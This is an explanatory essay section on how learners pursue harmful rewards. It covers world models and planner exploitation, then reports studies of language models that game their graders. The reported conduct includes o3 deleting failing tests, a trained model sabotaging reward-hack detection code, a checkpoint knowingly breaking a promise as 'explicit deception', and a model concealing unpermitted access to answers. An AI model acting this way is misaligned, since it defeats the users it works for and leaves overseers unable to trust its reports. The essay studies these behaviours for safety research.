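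In a second experiment, with 40 students, Zaval and Gureckis compared the circle that players passed twice with one that they passed only once. The average share of Long-term choices was almost the same, at 52% and 54%, but the players explored differently. Some players with the double circle spent much of their time near the point where the light was about to return to its starting position. They seemed to be trying to keep the light from reaching a position that they associated with low payoffs, although on the second pass the same position meant high ones.

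Accurate information can make people choose worse if it concerns only the next step. The University of Texas at Austin's *Armed with information people make poor choices study finds* (2010) describes a 250-trial experiment by Otto and Love with a similar conflict between quick and later gains. Participants who received full and accurate information about the immediate payoff they gave up by choosing the long-term option took the quick payoff more than twice as often as those who received false information or none. The accurate information kept reminding them that the option that was worse overall paid more immediately.

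Whether a learner's knowledge connects a choice to the later loss therefore predicts its choices better than how much it knows. Ten lights make this connection visible, while five lights on a double circle obscure it. Accurate information about the forgone payoff draws attention away from the connection.

### How much experience a perfect learner would need

People might fail at these games because they are impulsive or because the games are hard to learn. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, compared people with an ideal learner to find out. Twelve students made 800 choices between two buttons, each of which could pay 2 cents. If n is the number of times a student had pressed the better button in the last ten trials, the probabilities of winning were

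better button: (2/3) × (n / 10)
tempting button: 1/3 + (2/3) × (n / 10).

Always pressing the better button would earn a student $10.67 on average, and always pressing the tempting one would earn $5.33. The students pressed the better button 46.4% of the time and earned $7.72 on average. Seven of the twelve significantly favoured the tempting button and three significantly favoured the better one. The group as a whole did not improve significantly over the session.

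Pressing the tempting button once raises the chance of winning on that trial by a third and lowers it by a fifteenth on each of the next ten trials. The total loss is twice the gain, but it is hard to detect because it is spread over ten later trials.

The ideal learner had perfect memory and used Bayes' rule to infer how many past choices mattered, which sequences of choices were equivalent, and how often each button paid in each case. Sims and colleagues gave it each student's choices and winnings up to the halfway point. For about half the students, it calculated that always pressing the tempting button would earn the most in the long run. It also favoured the tempting button when it played the game itself. When it pressed the buttons at random, it needed more than 20,000 trials, or about 24 hours for a person, to identify the better button.

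The learner makes this mistake because it has too little data to form a correct world model. It aims for the best long-term total and calculates well, so the cause is neither impulsiveness nor a shortage of computing power. The result depends on the learner's starting assumptions. Sims and colleagues let it consider a very wide range of rules, and they acknowledge that a person who expected a simple rule might learn faster. They also do not apply their conclusion to smokers, many of whom already know about the long-term harm.

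How the learner explored mattered as much as how much it explored. Pressing the better button on 75% of trials did not help, because occasional presses of the tempting button were then nearly always rewarded, which made that button look even more attractive. A learner that repeated its last choice 75% of the time could form an accurate model in roughly the 800 trials the students had. Long runs of the same choice let the delayed effects build up until they are visible. Most reinforcement learners explore by taking single random actions, which hides this kind of harm.

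The ideal learner also learned faster when the game labeled the hidden state, as the lights on Mars did, and when payoffs depended on five past choices instead of ten. The second change made learning about a hundred times faster.

### The same limits with a misspecified reward

In all these cases, the harm lowered the learner's reward. The simulated agents lost 1.2 points on a typical step in the harmful region, the Mars players produced less oxygen, and the students won fewer cents. Their mistakes were estimation errors, and each learner would have received more of its own reward by choosing differently.

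The result changes if the reward in Ognibene and colleagues' environment leaves out the losses. From the start, a reward of 10 four moves away has a discounted value of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, while the healthy reward, collected every three moves forever, is worth about 3. A planner with 500 updates would have good reason to choose the 10 every time, and more experience would confirm its choice. The improvement in planning that reduced addiction to zero when the losses were included would now lead to the harmful behaviour.

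The limits could protect some agents. An agent that had spent a long safe period at the healthy reward might seldom try the 10, and the hot stove effect might keep a learner away from a harmful option that happened to give a disappointing reward on the first try. This protection would depend on luck. Most planners with 50 updates chose the 10 even when the losses counted, and leaving the losses out would make the 10 more attractive.

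A designer who sees a weak planner return to the harmful reward therefore cannot tell from its behaviour whether it underestimated the losses or its reward signal omitted them. Giving the planner more updates would help, because it should eventually stop if it had underestimated the losses but continue if the signal omitted them. The designer could also compare how much reward addicted and healthy agents collect. Addicted agents earn less than healthy ones in the original environment, where the reward signal includes the losses, but they would earn more if it omitted them.

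## Whether a learned world model represents the harm at all

More planning helps only if the planner's world model represents the harm. Most modern world models are neural networks with limited capacity, and what they retain depends on what researchers train them to predict. Some researchers train the model to predict only rewards and values, while others train it to predict what the agent will observe. Both kinds of model have to represent the harm if the reward signal counts it, but if the signal leaves it out, only training on observations encourages the model to represent it.

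### Models trained to predict reward and value

A robot that carries parcels across a park doesn't need to predict how the leaves will move. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should predict only what planning will use. They start from a single planning update. For a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number, the update is

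(T_π v)(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ × v(s′) ],

where the average covers the actions a that π might take in state s and the states s′ that might follow. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and every function in those sets.

Adding policies or functions rules out more models. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model of the environment qualifies. With smaller sets, many inaccurate models also qualify, which Grimm and colleagues see as an advantage because some of these models are much simpler. They tested models of limited capacity on two small grid tasks and a pole-balancing task. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when capacity was tight.

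On the fork with uncounted harm, every reward after the first step is 0, so every state in both corridors has a value of 0 under any policy, and only the fork has a different value. A model in which R and S both lead into the same empty corridor therefore gives the same updates for these value functions as the true model. It still values R at 10 and S at 1, so it predicts the reward signal perfectly, but it does not represent the harm. If the signal counted the five penalties, the first states of the two corridors would have values of −15 and 0 without discounting, and the model would have to distinguish them.

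*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) says that value-equivalent models can ignore aspects of the environment that are unrelated to the task. In practice, the reward defines the task, so if a misspecified reward leaves out the harm, the model can ignore the harm too.

The best-known program of this type is MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). It turns an observation, such as an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and updates that list for each move it considers. It is trained to predict the reward, the value and the move that a search would choose over the next few steps. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules,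 at Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new record across 57 Atari games.

A MuZero-style agent on the fork could still represent the harm by accident, since its training doesn't penalise extra information. Training would also favour representing a harm that later affected the reward. For example, if injured people blocked the corridor and slowed the agent down, it would represent them as an obstacle.

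### Models trained to predict observations

Agents in the Dreamer series learn to predict what they will observe. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, without playing the game itself during training. It learned in three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict the next video frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. This phase used no rewards.
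2. Hafner and colleagues added outputs that predict the player's actions and the reward for each of 20 tasks. The rewards were yes-or-no signals based on events in the recordings.
3. The agent practised inside the world model. The reward output scored each imagined sequence, and reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to raise the score.

Dreamer 4's network is designed to predict frames only from earlier frames and the agent's actions, so the current task cannot influence the predictions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings, but it found them in only 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games. Human players who tried 16 tasks inside its world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model.

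If the harm after R is visible, a model like this should learn to predict all five harmful steps. Its reward output would learn from the signal to predict 0 for each of those steps, so the agent would still value R at 10 and take it, even though its imagined trips through R include the harm.

| Harm after R | Model trained on reward and value | Model trained on observations |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and counted | Has to represent it | Has to represent it |
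| Visible but uncounted | Has no reason to represent it | Represents it but gives it no weight |
| Neither visible nor counted | Has no reason to represent it | Has no reason to represent it |

When the reward omits a harm, people can find and correct the omission more easily if the model represents that harm. Hafner and colleagues can turn their agent's imagined sequences back into video, so a person could see what the model predicts will happen after R. MuZero's hidden states have no fixed meaning, so a person who inspected its plan might learn only that R is worth 10.

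Suppose the designers then add the five penalties to the reward signal. The Dreamer-style agent has to learn a new reward output for states it can already predict, and it can train its new policy in imagination without taking R again. An agent whose model merged the two corridors would first have to learn to tell them apart, from new trips or from stored recordings of old ones.

Models that predict observations also lose information. Dreamer 4's predictions are consistent only over the last 9.6 seconds, so something that has been out of view for longer can change or disappear. Items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or turn into other items. Part of the training compares images pixel by pixel, so an error about a harm that takes up only a few pixels may add very little to the training loss.

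A harm that never appears in the agent's observations is missing from the training data. In the Tomato Watering task, for example, the bucket hid the drying tomatoes from the agent.

Delayed harm also remains a problem, even when the reward includes a penalty for it. Dreamer 4 takes 20 actions per second and uses a discount factor of 0.997, so a penalty one minute away has a weight of 0.997¹²⁰⁰, or about 2.7%.

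### What an agent that can reach many goals must know

A model-free agent has no separate world model to inspect, but it may still have learned where its actions lead. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned this.

A goal in their theorem is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. Someone who can give the agent goals and see what it does can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

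√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method makes the agent choose between two goals that it can't achieve together, and its choice shows which one it is more likely to achieve. For example, the agent might have to commit to one of two outcomes of trying an action 50 times: the action leads to the kitchen at most k times, or more than k times. Varying k shows where the agent switches, which gives an estimate of how often the action leads to the kitchen.

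For an optimal agent and goals with 51 sub-goals (n = 51), the error for a transition with a probability of 50% is at most 10 percentage points. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the bound is 2 points, which is twice the probability itself. The agent's world model could therefore omit a harm that follows an action once in a hundred times. Lowering that bound to less than half a point would take goals with about 800 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues say more generally that agents that are imperfect or have short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

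Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The theorem seems to hold approximately even when some of its assumptions fail. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. The original proof covers only agents that see the full state, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that don't, and to agents with a narrower range of goals.

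The theorem's implications for the harm after R depend on the agent's goals. An agent that can follow the instruction "go to the third state in R's corridor" as reliably as "stay out of R's corridor" must have learned where R leads. An agent that has only learned to collect points has a single goal, and the theorem guarantees nothing about what it knows. Most useful agents would fall between these two cases. A household robot might be able to put any object in any room, and so know a great deal about objects and rooms, without having learned which of its actions wake the baby. If none of an agent's goals depends on a harm, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent has learned to predict it.

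An agent that has learned about the harm may still not use that knowledge. Richens and colleagues stress that their result concerns the information contained in the policy, not whether the agent plans with it. They suggest that people could extract the world model and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. In the fork example, the designers might learn about R's corridor from the agent's policy and then correct the reward.

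### Model exploitation

A world model can also be wrong about consequences that the reward does count. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this problem by analogy with the definition of hackable rewards by Skalse and colleagues. Let T be the environment's real transition probabilities and T′ the model's estimates, with the same reward function for both. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

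J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π),

where J is a policy's expected total reward under the transitions in the subscript. In other words, the model ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Suppose the reward signal on the fork includes all five penalties, but the world model wrongly predicts that R leads into the harmless corridor. The planner values R at 10 and S at 1, although R is actually worth −5. It takes R, as it would if the reward had left out the harm, but here the cause is an estimation error in the world model.

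Such reversals are almost unavoidable when the learner can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction. The paper proves that every imperfect model then ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks all policies correctly or either the real or the modeled transitions give every policy the same value. The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its real and predicted values. If some change raises one and lowers the other, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no policy has such a change, the two values always rise and fall together, so the model ranks every policy correctly.

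The theorem still holds if the learner considers only policies that are close to optimal or nearly deterministic. But like the theorem on rewards, it shows only that a reversed pair of policies exists, not that the planner would choose the worse one.

Planners tend to choose plans that their models overestimate, because they look for the highest predicted value. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 untested plans that are all worth 0, and its predictions have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The best-looking plan will have a predicted value of about 16 on average, compared with about 8 if there were only ten plans. A planner that searches more widely can therefore overestimate its chosen plan by more, even though its model is no worse.

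*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. If a wrong model reverses the order of two policies, then some wrong reward reverses it in the real environment. On the fork, one such reward gives +1 for every step on R's path and −1 for every step on S's path. "Always R" then scores 6 and "always S" scores −6, the same order the wrong model produced.

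A wrong reward signal can cause mistakes that no error in the world model could cause. Suppose an agent should press button A at every step, but its reward signal gives a point for pressing button B, and so ranks B above A. An agent with the true reward would rank the buttons correctly even if its world model were wrong about what they lead to, because the true reward depends only on which button the agent presses. Perfecting the world model would therefore eliminate exploitation of the model's errors, but not all reward hacking.

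A wrong model can also make a correct reward function useless. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, gives the example of a simple video game in which a ship shoots at targets. The agent loses 1 point for each shot and earns 10 for a hit, or 20 for a bullseye. The world model predicts each pixel from a small area around it, so it sometimes fails to account for a bullet just below a target and produces an image that could never occur in the game. A reward function that is correct for every real state can still assign any value to this image.

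In the fork example, a model might predict a blurred version of R's corridor that doesn't resemble any real state, and the reward function might give it 0 instead of −3. The plan would then leave out a harm that the reward signal includes. To address this, Talvitie runs the model alongside the real environment and trains the reward function to give each imagined state the reward of the real state at the same step. In his experiments, planning with a flawed model could be catastrophic even with a "perfect" reward function, but this training could produce good plans.

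### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Small reversals may not matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also considers only those larger than some tolerance ε. A reversal counts if the real environment favours one policy by more than ε and the model favours the other by more than ε. Let δ now stand for the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as the share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as

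1 / (1 − γ) ≤ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

The left side is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter to a learner with discount γ. The right side is the *safe horizon*.

With a tolerance of 1 and a maximum model error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which allows a discount factor of up to about 0.909. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends the safe horizon to 101 steps and allows the common discount factor of 0.99. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

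A shorter horizon brings back the problem of late harm. The rewards on the fork range from −3 to 10, so a tolerance of 1.3 points is a tenth of the range, or ε = 0.1. If the model's largest error is 1%, the safe horizon is about 3.7 steps and the highest allowed discount is about 0.73. At that discount, the five penalties are discounted so heavily that R is worth about 3.5 and S is worth 1, so the planner takes R even if its model of the corridor is perfect. The planner rejects R only at a discount above roughly 0.83, which would require the model's largest error to fall to about a third of 1%.

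The formula gives the exact worst case, but most models do not reach it. In the paper's two examples of exploitable models, both with a discount of 0.9, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allowed reversals of almost 9 in each.

### Avoiding uncertain predictions

A planner that can detect where its model is unreliable can shorten its horizon only there. Models tend to be least accurate about behaviour that is rare in their training data. To test this, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents on two control tasks and the Atari game *Breakout*, then compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a policy with the rewards the policy earned. The predictions became less accurate as the policy moved further from the one that had collected the data, which limited how much planning could improve the agent's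 behaviour.

MuZero is partly protected against this because its search favours moves to which its policy network already gives a high probability. He et al. found that this steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes three other methods that are pessimistic by design. MOPO trains several models and lowers a plan's predicted reward where they disagree. MOReL stops an imagined sequence when the uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO lowers the values of unfamiliar actions without estimating the uncertainty explicitly.

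When the reward counts the harm, pessimism can make the planner avoid R on the fork, as a simplified version of the first method shows. Suppose two of three models miss the penalties, so the three predict values of 10, 10 and −5 for R. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 7.1. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average gives R a score of −2.1, so the planner takes S, which all three models value at 1.

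The drawback is that the planner also avoids good options when it has little data on them. If the models predicted 0, 5 and 10 for an option that was really worth 5, its score would be 0.9, and the planner would again choose S. Bhamidipaty and colleagues make this criticism of all three methods, which become more reliable but lose some of their ability to generalise beyond the data.

Like the earlier method of discounting uncertain rewards, pessimism fails if every model makes the same mistake, and it does nothing about uncounted harm.

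### Repairing the model with judgements of realism

RENEW tries to correct the model where it is uncertain instead of keeping the planner away from those regions. More data from the real environment would do this, but collecting it can be expensive or dangerous, as with near-crashes of self-driving cars. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that people can easily see that an object shouldn't pass through a wall, even if they couldn't demonstrate the task themselves. RENEW therefore uses people's judgements about which of two imagined events is more realistic.

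The mathematics is similar to that of learning rewards from people's choices, but the world model's own probabilities take the place of the reward. For two single steps, A and B, the predicted probability that a judge will choose A as more realistic is

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)),

where p is the probability that the world model gives to each step. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that an agent walking into a wall will pass through it and a 10% chance that the wall will stop it. It then predicts that a judge will choose the second outcome with a probability of 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%. If the judge does choose it, training raises the model's probability for being stopped relative to passing through.

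The wording of the question can change a judge's answer. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of two imagined routes through a maze, one that reaches the goal in seven steps and another that takes three because it goes through a wall. Asked which route is *better*, a judge may well choose the shorter one, but asked which is more *realistic*, the same judge would choose the longer one. If developers use the first answer to train a reward, the agent learns to prefer plans that depend on the world model's mistake. If they use it to train the world model, the model assigns a higher probability to passing through walls.

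The same thing could happen on the fork. A judge shown two imagined trips through R's corridor, one with the five harms and one without, will probably prefer the harmless trip. Training the world model on that preference would teach it that R is safe.

To choose its questions, RENEW trains three copies of the world model and measures where their predictions differ. It generates imagined steps mostly from those states, collects judgements, updates the models and repeats the measurement. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on mazes after training each copy on 500 real steps. They compared it with a version whose questions started from randomly chosen states. Both versions used 1,600 judgements, and the table shows the percentage of steps that the models predicted correctly.

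| Maze size | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In the 10 × 10 maze, RENEW reduced the share of wrong predictions from 12.4% to 2.8%. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, random questions made an already trained model slightly worse, while RENEW's questions improved it.

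These results are promising, but the environments were small, and the judge was a program that knew the real outcome and never made a mistake. Learning a model from scratch this way also takes many judgements. In another test, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million judgements to reach an accuracy similar to what 1,000 observed steps gave.

The repaired models were evaluated on prediction accuracy and remaining uncertainty, but not on whether a planner still exploited them. A planner could still exploit a model with high average accuracy, because the safe horizon depends on the model's single worst error, δ. If the model is certain that the agent can take one step through a wall when it really can't, δ is 1, and with a tolerance of 1 the safe horizon is only two steps.

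Judgements of realism also work best for obvious mistakes, the kind Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim to correct. A world model that leaves out the harm after R predicts an ordinary, empty corridor, which looks realistic. A judge would need to know about the harm already to reject that prediction.

### Plans that do harm the first time

Most of the corrections discussed so far come after the learner has made the mistake at least once. They depend on the learner and everyone around it being able to recover from the first mistake.

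Suppose a third branch opens at the fork and the learner has never taken it. The branch is worth −1,000, but the world model predicts 50 because the branch resembles others that went well. A Q-learner with no experience of the branch has no particular reason to prefer it and might take it only when exploring at random. The planner takes it on its next visit because of the prediction. Its model may be accurate afterwards, but the planner has already lost as much as it would by choosing R over S about 167 times.

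Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a real accident with a similar cause. A robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on, dragging the person. Data from the accident could improve later versions of the model, but only after the pedestrian had been injured.

The same problem can arise when the world model is accurate and the people giving feedback make no mistakes. A reward model trained on human feedback learns only from outcomes that people have rated, and it can be badly wrong about outcomes unlike those. A planner can search its world model and find such an outcome with a very high predicted reward. If its plan does limited harm, people give it a low rating and the reward model improves. If the plan does irreversible harm, or prevents people from giving further ratings, the correction comes too late.

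Pessimism offers some protection, since the third branch is unfamiliar and the predictions of several models would probably differ there. People could also review plans before the agent carries them out. A reviewer who could watch the imagined sequence might recognise a harm that the reward left out, which is a strong reason to prefer models that predict observations. But the reviewer can see the harm only if the model predicts it, and the model has the least data about branches that nobody has tried.

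## Whether language models that recognise a faulty reward stop pursuing it

Language models can often recognise the harm in a plan themselves, as a reviewer must, because they have learned about most kinds of harm from text and can usually tell what the person who set a task wanted. If knowing about a harm were enough to correct a reward that omits it, language models should be among the first learners to make that correction.

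Language models do not fit neatly into either the model-free or the model-based category. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which teaches it a lot about cause and effect. They then usually train it further with a model-free method such as PPO, using scores from a grader, which may be a set of software tests, another model or a network trained on human ratings. This procedure does not search through predicted futures. But it adjusts the same network that learned to predict text, and many current models write out their reasoning before they act, including what they expect an action to lead to. A language model can therefore plan, even though it was trained without a separate planner.

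At the fork, such a model might accurately describe all five harms that follow R and still choose R, because R earned 10 points every time it came up in training.

### Cheating that the model can identify

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that several new models had cheated on its programming and research tasks. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a larger, more general set. A likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring program in the first set. METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

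Ignorance explains older cases of reward hacking. The agent that drove its boat in circles to collect points had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. Ignorance does not explain o3's behaviour, but asking a model about an action afterwards is a weak test of what it considered at the time. The model may judge the action correctly when asked, without having considered whether it was wrong while acting.

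Byrnes doubts that "reward hacking" is the right name for much of this. In *steve2152's Shortform* (begun in 2019), a page of his short comments, he defines the term as getting a high reward in training by a strategy that the reward's designer did not want. But o3 has no reward to gain when it cheats for a customer. If the customer writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat" and o3 deletes the tests that the code was failing, it has also disobeyed the instruction, so it is hard to name any objective on which it did well.

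Byrnes's objection is partly about causes. Cheating may have earned o3 rewards during training and then become a general tendency. Alternatively, OpenAI's training may have been impossible to cheat but reinforced the pursuit of results so strongly that o3 began to cheat elsewhere. Closing loopholes in the training tasks would help only in the first case. One reply pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code to fit particular test cases, and that Anthropic had traced this to reward hacking in training. Byrnes then became more sympathetic to the first explanation for o3, but still thought it wrong to say that a model had "reward-hacked" a customer's problem.

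Another reply suggested a specification error that could encourage false claims of success. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so training favours the guess.

### Effects of rewarding cheating

Anthropic tested the first explanation directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways that the training had not rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary conversations,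 but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated almost every time, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The actions and rewards were much the same with or without these instructions, so what the model learned from them seems to have depended on whether it understood cheating as a violation. Its knowledge of what people wanted therefore affected its other behaviour but did not stop the cheating.

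The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) used four environments with different loopholes, including one where the model could tamper with its reward and one where it evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

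### Reward hacking and reward seeking

A model that knows about graders can also act on its beliefs about them, which researchers call *reward seeking*. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, distinguishes this from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). The boat hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example by deciding not to cheat on a coding task because a grader would probably notice. The model then does what its developers want, but would stop if it thought the grader was absent or easy to fool.

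The fork shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose a model assigns probability q to its grader counting the five harms after R. It expects a reward of 10 − 15q from R and 1 from S, so a reward seeker takes R whenever q is below 60%. A model that aims to avoid the harm itself takes S whatever q is. If the grader counts the harm every time in training, and both models predict this, both always take S, so training doesn't favour either model.

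### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed models' beliefs about what the grader rewards and observed whether their behaviour followed, to tell the two kinds of model apart. They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one such case, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

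They instead trained the models on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, that treated the new belief as established fact. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI model acting on it, so that a model could not just copy the behaviour.

A single new belief was not enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it, the model may have concluded that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party and trained two copies of each model with the preferences reversed. For a style f, the measure is

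grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party wants the opposite) − (rate of f when the grader wants the opposite and the other party wants f).

A model that used f 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second would have a gap of 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the other party would have a negative gap.

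The design resembles the devaluation experiments on rats because the models also received no new reward for the behaviour before the test. The documents changed which action the model predicted would be rewarded, whereas devaluation changes how much an animal wants the reward. However, neither change would affect a pure habit.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the extra training may not have fully reversed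 this.

### Later stages of training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved copies) of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The beliefs concerned three harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The four conflicting parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European Union law. The researchers trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three styles, six pairings of the parties and two directions.

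On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had only become better at learning from documents, since that should have affected every pairing. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

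Højmark and colleagues then used the same method on honesty. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty. Others described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that demanded finishing the task at all costs. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

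| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying a report, gave a similar pattern.

In one of the late checkpoint's transcripts, the model recognised the problem but did not avoid it. It recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task got done. It predicted that an honest admission would fail the grader's tests, called its own plan "explicit deception", and carried it out. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how common such reasoning is. On tests designed to bring it out, the early and late checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to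 42%. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), includes a case in which the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones.

The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so the last column of the table does not show that it was simply less honest. It had become more responsive to the reward in both directions. In the fork, correcting the reward would therefore move such a model from R to S quickly, perhaps before it received a single penalty, but the model would go back to R if it came to believe that the penalty no longer applied.

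The experiment gives limited evidence about the models people use, because its checkpoints had no safety training and the documents may have had side effects. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general.

The effect may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This result is hard to reconcile with Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, unless Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the model learned less from the documents.

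### Evidence from reward hackers and newer models

Training models to hack rewards also made them more sensitive to their grader. Højmark and colleagues applied their measure to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained this way. Averaged over the three opponents, the gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged to have learned to hack less thoroughly.

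Højmark and colleagues collect results for newer models from developers and outside testers. These results come from different methods and do not form a single series. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Anthropic reported that a model in the Claude Mythos line obtained the correct answers to a task without permission and then tried to make its result look less suspicious, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought its developers approved.

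A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5's internal representations of easily exploited environments differed from those of other environments, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so it had been using what it knew about the grader to earn reward. These results do not measure how often a model that is aware of a grader sides with it against users.

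### Why varied training can favour reward seeking

One might expect more varied training to solve the problem, because a trick that works in one environment usually fails in others. But working out what the grader wants is useful in nearly all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model that divides a language model's attempts into those that seek reward and those that do not. If p is the share of attempts that seek reward, the model behaves much like the equations biologists use for competing types in a population:

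change in p ∝ p × (1 − p) × (average reward with seeking − average reward without it).

Reward seeking becomes more common for as long as it yields more reward than ordinary skill at the task, which also improves with training.

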